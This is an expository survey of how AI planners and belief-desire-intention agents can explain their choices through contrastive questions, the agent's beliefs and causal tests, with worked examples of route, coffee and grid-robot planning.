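# Explaining AI planning decisions through differences in agents' knowledge and beliefs

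## What it means to explain an agent's choice of plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A program called a planner starts from a planning problem, which consists of a starting situation, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before an agent can take it, effects, and usually a cost in time, money or risk. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal or, where events can turn out in more than one way, a rule for choosing the next action as they unfold. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses and acts in this way, whether a person, a robot or software.

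A plan shows how to reach a goal, but not why the agent chose it over other plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues make this point at the start of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Explaining the choice means giving the agent's reasons, many of which concern what it believed when it chose.

### The world and the agent's beliefs about it

A planner has access to the world only through a description of it, which together with the goal forms its planning model. According to Krarup and colleagues, two models of the same task can differ in the actions with their conditions and effects, the objects and their properties, the goal, the constraints on an acceptable plan, and the preferences and metric (such as total time) by which the planner ranks plans. A difference in any of these can change the plan.

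Much of the agent's model consists of beliefs about the world, such as that a certain door is open or that a certain lift works. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. In a simple planner, it is an entry in a table that the program consults. Most formal work uses "knowledge" to mean a true belief. Philosophers usually require more, since few people would call a lucky guess knowledge, but the simpler definition is enough for comparing what two agents base their plans on.

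If a lift broke down an hour ago but the planner's model still lists it as working, the planner will send people to it. The plan will fail when they reach the lift, even though it was the right plan given the model. The explanation for the plan is therefore the lift's status in the model, rather than its actual state.

An agent is often unsure which situation it is in. It then represents its belief by assigning a probability to each possible situation, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To compare plans, it calculates each plan's expected cost by multiplying the plan's cost in each situation by the probability of that situation and adding up the results.

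Suppose an assistant program is planning a user's route to the station. The stairs route takes 10 minutes and the lift route takes 14, but the stairs route takes an extra 30 minutes if the user cannot manage stairs. If the assistant assigns probability *p* to the user being unable to manage stairs, the stairs route has an expected time of 10 + 30*p* minutes, while the lift route takes 14 minutes whatever *p* is.

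Suppose two such assistants have the same goal, routes and costs. Agent A has read a message in which the user mentions a sprained ankle, and it sets *p* at 0.9. Agent B has not read the message and sets *p* at 0.05.

| | *p* | Stairs, expected minutes | Lift, minutes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 | 14 | lift |
| Agent B | 0.05 | 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11.5 | 14 | stairs |

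The two routes tie when 10 + 30*p* = 14, that is, when *p* is about 0.13. A would therefore have chosen the lift on much weaker evidence than it had, and B would have chosen it too with only a modest reason for concern.

Neither agent has made an arithmetic mistake, and the outcome will not show otherwise. If the ankle can bear the user's weight, A will have wasted four minutes. If it cannot, B's route will take 40 minutes. Either way, the explanation of each choice stays the same, because each agent chose based on the information it had at the time. The thin notion of knowledge needs care here, because a probability of 0.9 is neither true nor false. The two probabilities differ because A knows that the user sent a message about a sprained ankle and B does not.

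### Why this rather than that

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), the alternative they had in mind, but they often leave the foil unstated. Miller takes an example from the philosopher Garfinkel, in which a journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

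What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative the listener has in mind. "Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot" is a good explanation if the listener expected her to leave the door closed. It is useless if the listener expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The same applies to the assistant, A. "Because you have a train to catch" is a true explanation of why A planned the lift route, but it is an equally good reason to take the stairs. To explain why it chose the lift rather than the stairs, A has to cite something that favours only the lift, which here is the ankle.

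According to the research that Miller reviews, people ask contrastive questions mostly when something surprises them, so the foil is what they had expected to see. The foil therefore shows which part they do not understand. It also lets the explainer leave out whatever the two routes share, whereas a complete account of A's plan would include the station's opening hours, the position of the lift and much more.

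Some philosophers dispute that all explanation is contrastive. Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" is only a roundabout way of asking "why P and not-Q?", which would make contrast a feature of wording. Lipton replied that answering that question would require full explanations of both P and not-Q, which nobody who asks a contrastive question wants. Van Bouwel and Weber's objection seems fairer. They argue that some questions have no foil, because the person asking is simply curious how a fact fits into the world. This objection matters less for plans, since a planner's task is to select among alternatives.

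Krarup and colleagues also gathered some direct evidence about plans by showing 15 participants videos of plans from three domains. They collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how", and classed 151 (89.9 per cent) as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan. This figure slightly overstates the support for the thesis, because the largest class, with 75 questions, has the form "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", where the foil is merely the absence of the fact. Lipton had argued that such a question amounts to asking for all the causes of the fact, in which case the contrast no longer helps by narrowing down which causes to cite. Another 35 questions compared one action with a different one in the same situation. The sample is also small, and the researchers' hypothesis covered only people who already know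 the planning model well.

Comparing two agents allows a further kind of contrast. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where the foil Q never happened, from "why P but Q?", where Q did happen in another case. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keep the distinction and call the second form bi-factual. For example, "Why did A choose the lift rather than the stairs?" has a hypothetical foil, because A never chose the stairs, whereas "Why did A choose the lift while B chose the stairs?" compares two real choices.

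Lipton's Difference Condition suits the comparison of A and B rather well. It says that a good answer must cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the other case. Here, A read a message and B did not. A question about A alone provides no second history to compare, so answering it takes a causal test of A's belief to work out what A would have done if it had believed something else.

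### Beliefs, desires and values

A cause can make a difference to a choice and still be the wrong sort of explanation. An engineer could trace A's choice to the state of a memory chip, but few users would feel they had learned why A prefers the lift. Miller considers the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of everyday explanation the most complete. According to Malle, people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as in "he fell because the floor was wet". For intentional actions they mostly give reasons, meaning the desires, beliefs and values in light of which the person acted. They can also cite what shaped those reasons, such as culture, mood or personality, or what enabled the action to succeed.

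A reason explanation relies on the assumption that the agent is rational. In Malle's framework, as *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) summarises it, people expect an agent to pursue its desires efficiently, given its beliefs and values. An explanation can therefore be incomplete, as with "Because of your ankle", where the listener fills in both the goal and the calculation.

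Planners fit this scheme easily. Miller maps the goal of a planning problem onto desires, the model of the environment onto beliefs, and the intermediate states on the way to the goal onto intentions. He likens a planner's tendency to minimise cost to a personality trait, since it stays the same from one plan to the next. In the station example, A and B share the goal and the tendency to minimise expected time, which leaves the belief about the stairs to explain why their choices differ.

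Explaining a plan by citing the agent's beliefs differs slightly from how people ordinarily explain actions. Kashima and colleagues, whose experiments Miller reports, found that people prefer to cite a desire rather than a belief, and that they leave out a belief when it is clear from the listener's point of view. An assistant that left out its beliefs even when they were unclear to the listener would answer "to get you to the station quickly", which is useless to someone choosing between two routes to the station. The assistant needs to state the belief because the listener may not know that the assistant holds it.

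Everyday explanations also distinguish knowledge from belief, since a speaker can report someone's belief without endorsing it. Malle and colleagues give the example of a woman who has gone back indoors for her key. Asked why she went, a speaker can say that the key is in there or that she thinks it is. Both answers give the same reason, but the first suggests that the speaker agrees with her, while "she thinks" distances the speaker somewhat from her belief.

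Miller argues that people use the concepts of belief and desire to model and predict one another, whether or not these actually drive human behaviour. A simple planner is easier to explain than a person in this respect, because its belief is a stored value used in the calculation, and anyone with access can check it. With machines, the danger is mistaking a justification for an explanation. A justification gives reasons to think a decision is good, but it need not describe how the decision was made. For example, "The lift is safer for a sprained ankle" would justify the lift route even if the assistant had chosen it by tossing a coin.

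De Graaf and Malle have argued that people will want such explanations from machines because they ascribe human traits to artificial agents. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 participants in the UK. Each saw a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a plain machine with a gripper arm to a near-replica of a woman, and wrote down the explanation they would expect from it for each of ten chores. Most of the 1,800 answers implied mental capacities, chiefly perceiving, wanting and thinking. This was true for all three robots, but such answers were more common the more human the robot looked. For example, one participant who saw the plain machine wrote "Because the robot knows the users temperature preferences".

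However, the study coded answers generously, counting "The fridge was empty" as an appeal to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire. The majority therefore includes answers that contain no words for mental states. The study also measured what people expect to hear, which may differ from what would help them.

### What the listener may be missing

Explaining an action by a belief requires attributing that belief to someone. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and plans to others and reason from them. The classic test of this ability in children is the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. To answer correctly, the child has to reason from Sally's belief that the marble is still in the basket, which the child knows is false.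 In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a program working with people needs a similar ability, including an estimate of how those people picture the program itself. They point out that a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague.

The question "why the lift?" can likewise call for quite different answers, depending on where the gap is.

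Sometimes the user doesn't see how the plan follows from the agent's own beliefs. The user knows about the ankle and knows that A has read the message, but still thinks of the stairs as the quick way because they haven't compared 37 minutes with 14. Krarup and colleagues count limited reasoning, by the user or the planner, as a source of questions separate from any difference between their models. They report that when engineers automated drilling with a planner, the users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, and turned to particular actions in a plan only once they understood and trusted it. New facts are of little help to such users, who need to see how the beliefs lead to the plan or how much worse the alternative would have been.

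The gap can also be between two agents' beliefs. A user who has A on the phone and B on a laptop gets contradictory advice, and going through A's arithmetic will not explain the contradiction, because B's arithmetic is equally sound. The explanation has to name the information that one agent has and the other lacks. Another agent can also be the one who receives the explanation. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) expect artificial agents to question one another about their intended actions to negotiate common goals. If B asked A to explain its advice, the answer would probably change B's plan.

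The agent and the listener may also believe different things. People routinely adjust their explanations to such differences. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed that the partner already knew about George's character, and others believed that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. They chose explanations that supplied what the partner seemed to lack. Halpern and Pearl formalize this idea. They represent the listener by the set of situations that he or she considers possible, and an explanation supplies facts that rule some of these out until the cause is clear. In planning, the corresponding method is model reconciliation, which corrects the listener's planning model until the plan makes sense in it.

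"Because of your ankle" would satisfy a friend who is walking with the user and has not heard about the injury. The user already knows about the injury, but learns from this explanation that the assistant read the message and relied on it. Sometimes the agent, rather than the listener, has a mistaken belief. If the ankle healed last week, the user now knows which of A's beliefs is out of date and can correct it, and A will choose the stairs once *p* falls below 0.13.

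## Reading reasons from an agent's record of its beliefs and goals

Some programs store their beliefs and goals in much the same terms that people use to explain themselves. The best known are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a design that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on plans and practical reasoning in the 1980s. Explaining what such an agent did largely means looking up the beliefs and goals it held at the time. The hard part is choosing which to mention, because the record holds far more than most listeners want to hear.

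### How a BDI agent chooses

A BDI agent has desires as well as beliefs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes desires as states of the world the agent aims to bring about. The agent has an intention once it has selected a plan and committed to carrying it out.

A BDI agent usually picks from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a planner builds its plan from individual actions. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes the form of the library's plans in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. When an event, such as a new goal, matches the trigger, the agent checks the condition against its beliefs. If the condition holds, the agent can carry out the body, which consists of actions and further goals. For each further goal, the agent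 looks for another plan in the library.

These goals within goals form a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches. Some goals need all of their children, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others need only one, and each of their branches can have a condition that the agent must believe before taking that branch. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) divides the goals that need only one child further, because the reason for a choice depends on how the agent made it. The agent may choose freely among the branches whose conditions hold, or it may try the branches in a fixed order and take the first one whose condition holds. In the third case, the conditions exclude one another, so at most one branch is available.

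The running example in this line of work is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it.

| Where | Condition | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee |
| Shop | the agent has money | go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

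Getting a staff card is itself a goal with two branches. The agent can fetch its own card if it has one, or borrow a colleague's if a colleague is available.

### The full answer to "why did you do X?"

Early work on explainable BDI agents took the reasons for an action from a log of the agent's past mental states. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) illustrates the method of Harbers and colleagues with a boy who opened the window "because he believed someone was outside", or because he wanted to see who it was. That method used fixed patterns to pick out beliefs and goals. *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents a general procedure that works on any goal-plan tree. It also adds valuings, the third kind of reason in Malle's account, which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome.

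The procedure takes a question of the form "why did you do X?", the tree, and a log of what the agent did and which conditions held. It returns a set of desires, beliefs and valuings, called "explanatory factors". The steps below follow the version in Winikoff's 2026 paper.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, walked to the kitchen and got coffee there. It could also have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks why it fetched its own card.

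The desires come from the goals above the action in the tree. For "fetch own card", these are "get a staff card", "get kitchen coffee" and "get coffee". The procedure skips every goal that needs only one of its children, because the child is more informative. For example, an agent that wanted kitchen coffee also wanted coffee. This leaves one desire, for kitchen coffee.

To find the beliefs, the procedure first collects the preconditions (the conditions on the actions themselves) of X and of every action before X, leaving out any that an earlier step necessarily brought about. For instance, an agent that got coffee at the shop would not cite being at the shop, since walking there had already made that true. The procedure then adds the conditions on the branches that lead down to X. In the example, these two steps yield the beliefs that the agent had its own card and that a staff card was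 available.

For each goal where the agent had to pick one branch, the procedure then adds the conditions that failed on the other branches. This gives a third belief, that Ann was not in her office, which explains why office coffee was not an option. If the agent tries branches in a fixed order, the procedure adds only the failed conditions of the branches that come before the chosen one. It adds none when the conditions exclude one another, because the condition that held already implies that the others failed.

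Valuings cover the branches the agent could have taken but did not. In this example, the procedure reports that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The full answer therefore has six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings.

The valuings deserve some suspicion because the 2026 procedure infers them from the choice itself. If the agent could have gone to the shop but chose the kitchen, the procedure infers that it preferred the kitchen. An agent that chose between the two at random would get the same explanation. Winikoff and colleagues do better in the 2021 version, where they label each option with the quality, cost and distance of the coffee and write the agent's preferences among these into its program. The agent can then explain that it went to the shop because the coffee there is the best and quality matters most to it, or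 that it settled for poor coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that adding such labels to the newer procedure would be straightforward.

The 2021 version also covers preparation and failed attempts. An agent can explain that it paid at the shop in order to get coffee there. If it set out for Ann's office and found that she had just left for a meeting, it can explain its trip to the shop by adding that it had tried and failed to get coffee from her machine.

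### Turning the foil into a filter

Six reasons for fetching a card are too many for most listeners. Winikoff's 2026 extension uses a contrastive question to filter the full answer. Someone who asks "why X rather than F?" gets only the reasons for X that are relevant to the difference between X and F.

The filter compares the goals above the two actions, X and F. The full answer uses all of anc(X), the set of goals above X, while the contrastive answer uses anc(X) \ anc(F), the goals above X but not above F. For reasons that concern a choice of branch, the filter also keeps the lowest goal that X and F share, because the agent chose between them at that goal.

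The filter also drops the preconditions of all actions before X. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A person who asks about X implies that X was the first action to surprise them, since otherwise they would have asked about an earlier one.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card rather than borrowing a colleague's, the lowest shared goal is "get a staff card". The explanation leaves out everything about the goals above that one, so two factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that card to borrowing one.

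A foil that branches off higher up the tree removes far fewer factors. Under the same definition, the question "why did you fetch your own card rather than go to the shop?" leaves all six in place.

| Factor | Kind | Foil: borrow a colleague's card | Foil: go to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | desire | dropped | kept |
| Had its own card | belief | kept | kept |
| A staff card was available | belief | dropped | kept |
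| Ann was not in her office | belief | dropped | kept |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | valuing | kept | kept |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | dropped | kept |

At least two of the factors in the last column, Ann's absence and whose card to use, are irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop. The filter keeps them because it selects factors by their position in the tree. It keeps the reasons attached to every branch at the deciding goal, including branches that lead to neither X nor F, and every later choice on the path down to X.

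When the listener leaves the foil unstated, the procedure considers every valid foil and keeps a factor if it would survive for at least one of them:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/F), taken over all valid foils F

Here E(X/F) is the set of factors that answers "why X rather than F?". Intuitively, a valid foil F is an action the agent did not perform but could have performed in place of X. Checking this exactly would mean exploring the agent's possible runs. As a shortcut, Winikoff requires X and F to lie on different branches of a goal that needs only one of its children, and each to be a possible first action on its branch.

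Fetching its own card has three valid foils: borrowing a card, setting off for Ann's office and setting off for the shop. The shop foil alone keeps all six factors, so a question that doesn't state a foil gets the full answer. "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has no valid foil, because going to the kitchen always comes after getting a card and so is never the first action on a branch. The union of factors is therefore empty, even though someone who saw the agent heading for the kitchen might well ask this question with the shop in mind.

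When the foil is unstated, *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes it to be that the event did not happen. To explain why a vehicle took road A, one supposes that it did not and looks for an undesirable result, such as a longer journey. This always supplies a foil, but "not road A" covers every other road, and the length of the journey depends on which one the vehicle would have taken.

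### How much shorter the answers are

A filter can only shorten an answer, so Winikoff measured by how much. He generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes, with two to five children per goal and a maximum depth of five. These settings make the trees similar to a 22-node tree from earlier work by Broekens and colleagues. For each action in a tree, a program produced a run in which the agent performed that action. Where the agent had a free choice of branch, the program decided at random which of the other branches' conditions held. It then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

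Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same size, so the reduction grew as full answers got longer. This fits how the filter works. Full answers get longer because they include more preconditions of earlier actions and more conditions attached to goals high in the tree, and the filter always removes the preconditions and often the conditions. Winikoff also found substantial reductions in two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

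The test is less informative about the questions people would actually ask. It gave every valid foil the same weight, even those nobody was likely to have in mind, and it excluded actions that have no valid foil. It also measured only answers to questions that state the foil. In the coffee example, such an answer can be a third as long as the answer to a question that leaves the foil unstated. In a separate experiment with people, contrastive answers led to more trust than full ones, but participants did not consistently prefer them.

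### When the foil is wrong

One scenario from that experiment shows the problem with using a foil the listener does not have in mind. A robot making a pancake flips it with a spatula when the first side is ready. The full answer includes the robot's belief that the first side was ready. In the contrastive answer, Winikoff used throwing the pancake into the air as the foil, which left only "I did this because I have a spatula."

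The first side being ready is a reason to flip the pancake by either method, so the filter removes it. A listener who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake just then would therefore learn nothing from the filtered answer. Winikoff thinks this mismatch between question and answer plausibly explains why participants preferred the full answer in this case.

A similar problem arises in another scenario, in which a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The foil was charging the battery, and the contrastive answer was that the drone was not at the charging station. This answer explains why the drone had to travel before charging, but omits the low battery, which is why it needed to charge. Winikoff recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by having the user state it.

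Even with the right foil, the procedure works only if someone has built the tree and the log records which conditions held at each decision, including those on branches the agent did not take. Many agents lack a tree or a log this complete. An agent that stops checking as soon as it finds a usable branch may never have evaluated the rest.

Winikoff suggests extending the method to other kinds of agent by modelling their observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to them, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have done for plain "why?" questions. The resulting explanations would be weaker, because the beliefs would be an observer's hypotheses instead of entries that the agent consulted.

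### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

*Ex-Plan*, a 2026 workshop paper by Davies and Esfandiari, presents a method that works directly on the log and on the plans in the agent's program, without a separately built tree. The program is written in AgentSpeak, the language that Jason extends. In the main example, a household robot's owner asks for a beer. The robot orders beer online, and the user wants to know why it did not get one from the fridge.

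The method first searches the log for the plan that led to the order. That plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it. Next, the method searches the library for plans that contain the foil, getting a beer. If it finds several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the real plan, on the assumption that this is what the user had in mind. It then lists the conditions that the foil plan requires and the real plan does not:

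Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(real plan)

Pre stands for a plan's trigger and conditions. In the example, Davies and Esfandiari list only one result, the condition that beer is available in the fridge. By their definition, the list should also include the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer. The omission is harmless because that condition held at the time and could not have blocked the plan.

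Finally, the method searches back through the log from the robot's choice to the last event that made the missing condition false. Here, that event is the robot removing its belief that beer was available.

Davies and Esfandiari work out that Winikoff's filter would leave the same belief, that no beer was available. Unlike the filter, their method also identifies when the belief changed. If the belief is wrong, the user can then check the event that produced it.

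However, their method has no equivalent of valuings. It looks for whatever made the foil impossible, so it cannot explain why an agent passed over a foil that was possible. For example, it cannot answer "Why did you fetch your own card rather than borrow a colleague's?" because both cards were available. The method also needs a stated foil, and it can miss conditions that an agent derives from other beliefs by a rule, unless the log records the derivation.

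Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three small programs, including the beer robot, with one question each and no human participants. In another of the programs, a cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. The method returns two missing conditions: the dining room was no longer next on the list, and it was crowded. But the robot had taken the dining room off the list because it was crowded, so there was only one underlying reason.

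In the third program, an autonomous vehicle receives a report of heavy traffic and turns left at a junction instead of right. The missing condition is that the vehicle's chosen route goes right, and the event is the removal of that choice from its beliefs. This explanation is accurate, but it only means that the vehicle did not turn right because it no longer intended to. The passenger would want to hear about the traffic, which appears earlier in the log. The method can trace the cause further back when the log links each change of belief to the plan that produced it.

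A developer, by contrast, may want to see the deleted route entry. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes how to serve these different users by generating explanations from logs at several levels of abstraction.

### Beliefs that may have made no difference

Neither procedure checks whether the agent would have chosen differently without the beliefs cited in its explanation. For example, the full coffee answer lists six factors, including Ann's absence from her office. If the agent prefers office coffee, it went to the kitchen because Ann was out, but if it prefers kitchen coffee, her absence made no difference. Winikoff's procedure lists the belief in both cases because it only checks that the condition for office coffee failed. Similarly, having its own card is a good reason for the agent to fetch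 that card, but without it the agent could have borrowed a colleague's and got the same coffee.

The conditions in a goal-plan tree are also either true or false. If assistant A from the station example were a BDI agent, the stairs route might have the condition that the user can manage stairs, and the log would show that this condition failed. It would not show the probability A assigned to trouble, or how far that probability could have fallen without changing the route. Finding that limit requires changing the belief and letting the agent choose again.

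## Testing which belief caused the choice

Intervening on a belief tests whether it made a difference to an agent's plan. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, while the rest of the mechanism runs as before.

Anyone with access to the planner's program can run this test directly. An observer who sees only the agent's actions must first infer its beliefs, and can then run the test only on a model of the agent.

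### Changing one belief and planning again

In the station example, assistant A chose the lift after setting the probability *p* that the user could not manage stairs at 0.9. A test of that belief changes *p*, keeps the goal, routes and times fixed, and has A compare the routes again. The stairs save 4 minutes for a user who can manage them, and the delay for a user who cannot is 30 minutes. A therefore switches to the stairs when *p* falls below 4/30, or about 0.13. This threshold depends on A's other beliefs. If A expected a delay of only 8 minutes, the threshold would be 4/8, or 0.5. With *p* at 0.9, A would choose the stairs only if it expected a delay of less than about 4.4 minutes.

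A threshold alone can serve as an explanation: "I would have sent you up the stairs if I had thought the risk was below 13 per cent." In *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, Stein (2021) produces similar explanations for agents that have seen only part of their surroundings. Each explanation describes how the agent's beliefs would have to change for it to choose differently, such as its belief about how likely it is to reach the goal by exploring in some direction. A neural network estimates these likelihoods from images, and the planner uses them to plan.

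The result of the test depends on what replaces the belief. Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't change the plan, since the stairs route would still take 25 minutes on average. Lowering it to 0.05, the value A would presumably have used if it had never read the message, makes A choose the stairs. A's plan therefore depended on some concern about the ankle.

Only setting *p* itself isolates A's belief about the stairs. If the ankle heals without A finding out, A still chooses the lift, because nothing in its model has changed. Deleting the message before A reads it changes the plan, but it also removes anything else A would have learned from the message, such as that the user is running late.

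A belief is necessary if the agent would have chosen another plan without it, and sufficient if gaining it leads the agent to choose the plan. A's belief about the ankle is both. Its belief that the lift works is necessary, because without it A would have had to choose the stairs. But that belief is not sufficient, because A would have chosen the stairs if it had known the lift worked but had never heard about the ankle. Sufficiency always depends on the agent's other beliefs. For example, A's belief about the ankle would not lead it to choose a lift it thought was broken.

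### When either of two beliefs would have been enough

Suppose A has also seen a physiotherapy appointment in the user's calendar, and that either piece of evidence alone would raise *p* above the threshold.

| What A has seen | *p* | Stairs, expected minutes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and appointment | 0.95 | 38.5 | lift |
| Message only | 0.9 | 37 | lift |
| Appointment only | 0.5 | 25 | lift |
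| Neither | 0.05 | 11.5 | stairs |

Removing either the message or the appointment alone leaves the plan unchanged. If only necessary beliefs counted as causes, neither would count, even though A would have chosen the stairs if both were removed.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes in a way that handles such cases. Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use their definition from 2005. It starts with a weak cause. A variable X with the value x is a weak cause of an event if it meets two conditions:

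1. X has the value x, and the event occurs.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with values w, such that:
   - giving X some other value and setting W to w prevents the event;
   - with X back at x, the event occurs even if any part of W is set to w and any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.

X can also be a set of variables. A weak cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a weak cause.

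To test whether the message caused the choice, let W be the appointment and remove it. Without the message, A now chooses the stairs. With the message, A chooses the lift whether or not the appointment is there. The message is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the appointment. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility also accounts for how many other changes are needed before the choice depends on a given cause. A cause scores 1 if removing it alone would change the choice, and 1/2 if one other change is needed first. The message and the appointment each score 1/2.

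Whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables the analyst is willing to change. For example, if the coffee agent likes kitchen coffee best, no change to its beliefs about cards or money makes Ann's absence a cause of its going to the kitchen. If the analyst may also change the agent's preferences, her absence does become a cause, because an agent that liked office coffee best would have gone to the kitchen only if Ann was out. Most listeners would find it odd to be told that her absence was a cause, and keeping the preferences fixed avoids this result.

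### Writing the planner's calculation as a causal model

Nashed and Goldman apply the definition to a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard planning model for actions with uncertain results. An MDP consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. Each state combines several state factors, such as a robot's position and the time until it breaks down. Solving the MDP yields a policy, which is a plan that assigns an action to every state.

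Their method writes this calculation as a structural causal model. Such a model has context variables, which stay fixed during the analysis, and other variables that can be causes or effects. Equations determine how the variables affect one another. For an MDP, these are the equations that the planner solves anyway. The main one gives the value of a state s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

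V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′ with action a, R is the reward for doing so, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Changing one of the probabilities changes the values, which may change the action.

The method uses one causal model for questions about state factors and another for questions about rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states. In the first model, the factors determine the state, and the state determines the action. The policy stays fixed, so testing a factor means looking up what the agent would have done in a different state. In the second model, changing a reward, probability or value can alter the policy itself, so the planner has to run its calculation again.

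State factors represent the agent's beliefs about its current situation, and transition probabilities represent its beliefs about what its actions will do. Rewards correspond to desires.

To find the causes among the state factors, Nashed and Goldman use an algorithm called MeanRESP. It gives each factor, or set of factors, other values and checks whether the action changes. If it never does, the algorithm alters one other factor as well and tries again, then two, and so on, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows. Each cause gets a responsibility score:

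ρ = σ / (t(1 + β))

Here β is the number of other factors the algorithm had to alter, and t is the number of ways of altering them it tried. For each way that meets the definition, σ adds the share of the candidate's possible values that would change the action.

Their demonstration uses a robot in a small grid with four goals, each with its own reward. The robot knows its position, the time until it breaks down, and whether its cell is normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs. The table gives six of their nine scenarios.

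| Candidate causes | Situation | Action | Causes found, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| State factors | On a repair cell | repair | type of cell (0.64) |
| State factors | Two steps from failure | left | time to failure (0.85), position (0.68), type of cell (0.60) |
| Rewards | At a fork, repairs cost 1 | left | reward at goal 3 (0.55), reward at goal 1 (0.30) |
| Rewards | At the fork, repairs earn 2 | left | reward at goal 3 (0.55) |
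| Transitions | At the fork, goals 1 and 2 worth the same | left | probabilities for a move right (0.66) |
| Transitions | At the fork, goal 1 worth more than goal 2 | left | probabilities for a move right (0.66) and for a move left (0.56) |

In the second scenario, the time to failure comes first because the robot would have broken down on the way if it had gone straight to goal 2. The last two rows concern beliefs about what an action will do. A move left from the fork can end in either of two cells, and the probability of each matters only if goals 1 and 2 have different rewards.

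In the fourth scenario, a design error rewards the robot for being repaired. The robot goes left for repairs again and again and never visits goal 1, so the reward at goal 1 no longer appears in the list of causes. A developer who saw this could infer that the robot was no longer trying to reach the goal.

The list of causes also depends on the range of values the analyst allows. Nashed and Goldman let rewards vary between −100 and 100. The reward at goal 4 was already 100, so no permitted change could make it more attractive, and the method does not list it as a cause, though it might with a higher maximum. In the third and fourth scenarios, transition probabilities were part of the context, so they could not appear among the causes.

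### When the method is exact

The analysis is exact for state factors whenever the states are discrete. Nashed and Goldman prove that it is also exact for rewards, transitions and values when the problem has a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps. In such problems, the value of a state depends only on later states, so the variables form layers and the algorithm can trace causes back one layer at a time. The analyst still has to restrict rewards and probabilities to a limited set of values because they are continuous.

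If a planning problem has no fixed end, the value of a state can depend on itself, for instance when a robot can return to a cell it has left. Nashed and Goldman approximate the solution by cutting the problem off a set number of steps ahead and keeping only the influences of more distant states on nearer ones. Large problems also need approximation, because each additional state factor can at least quadruple the worst-case running time. For these, MeanRESP can test a sample of the possible combinations.

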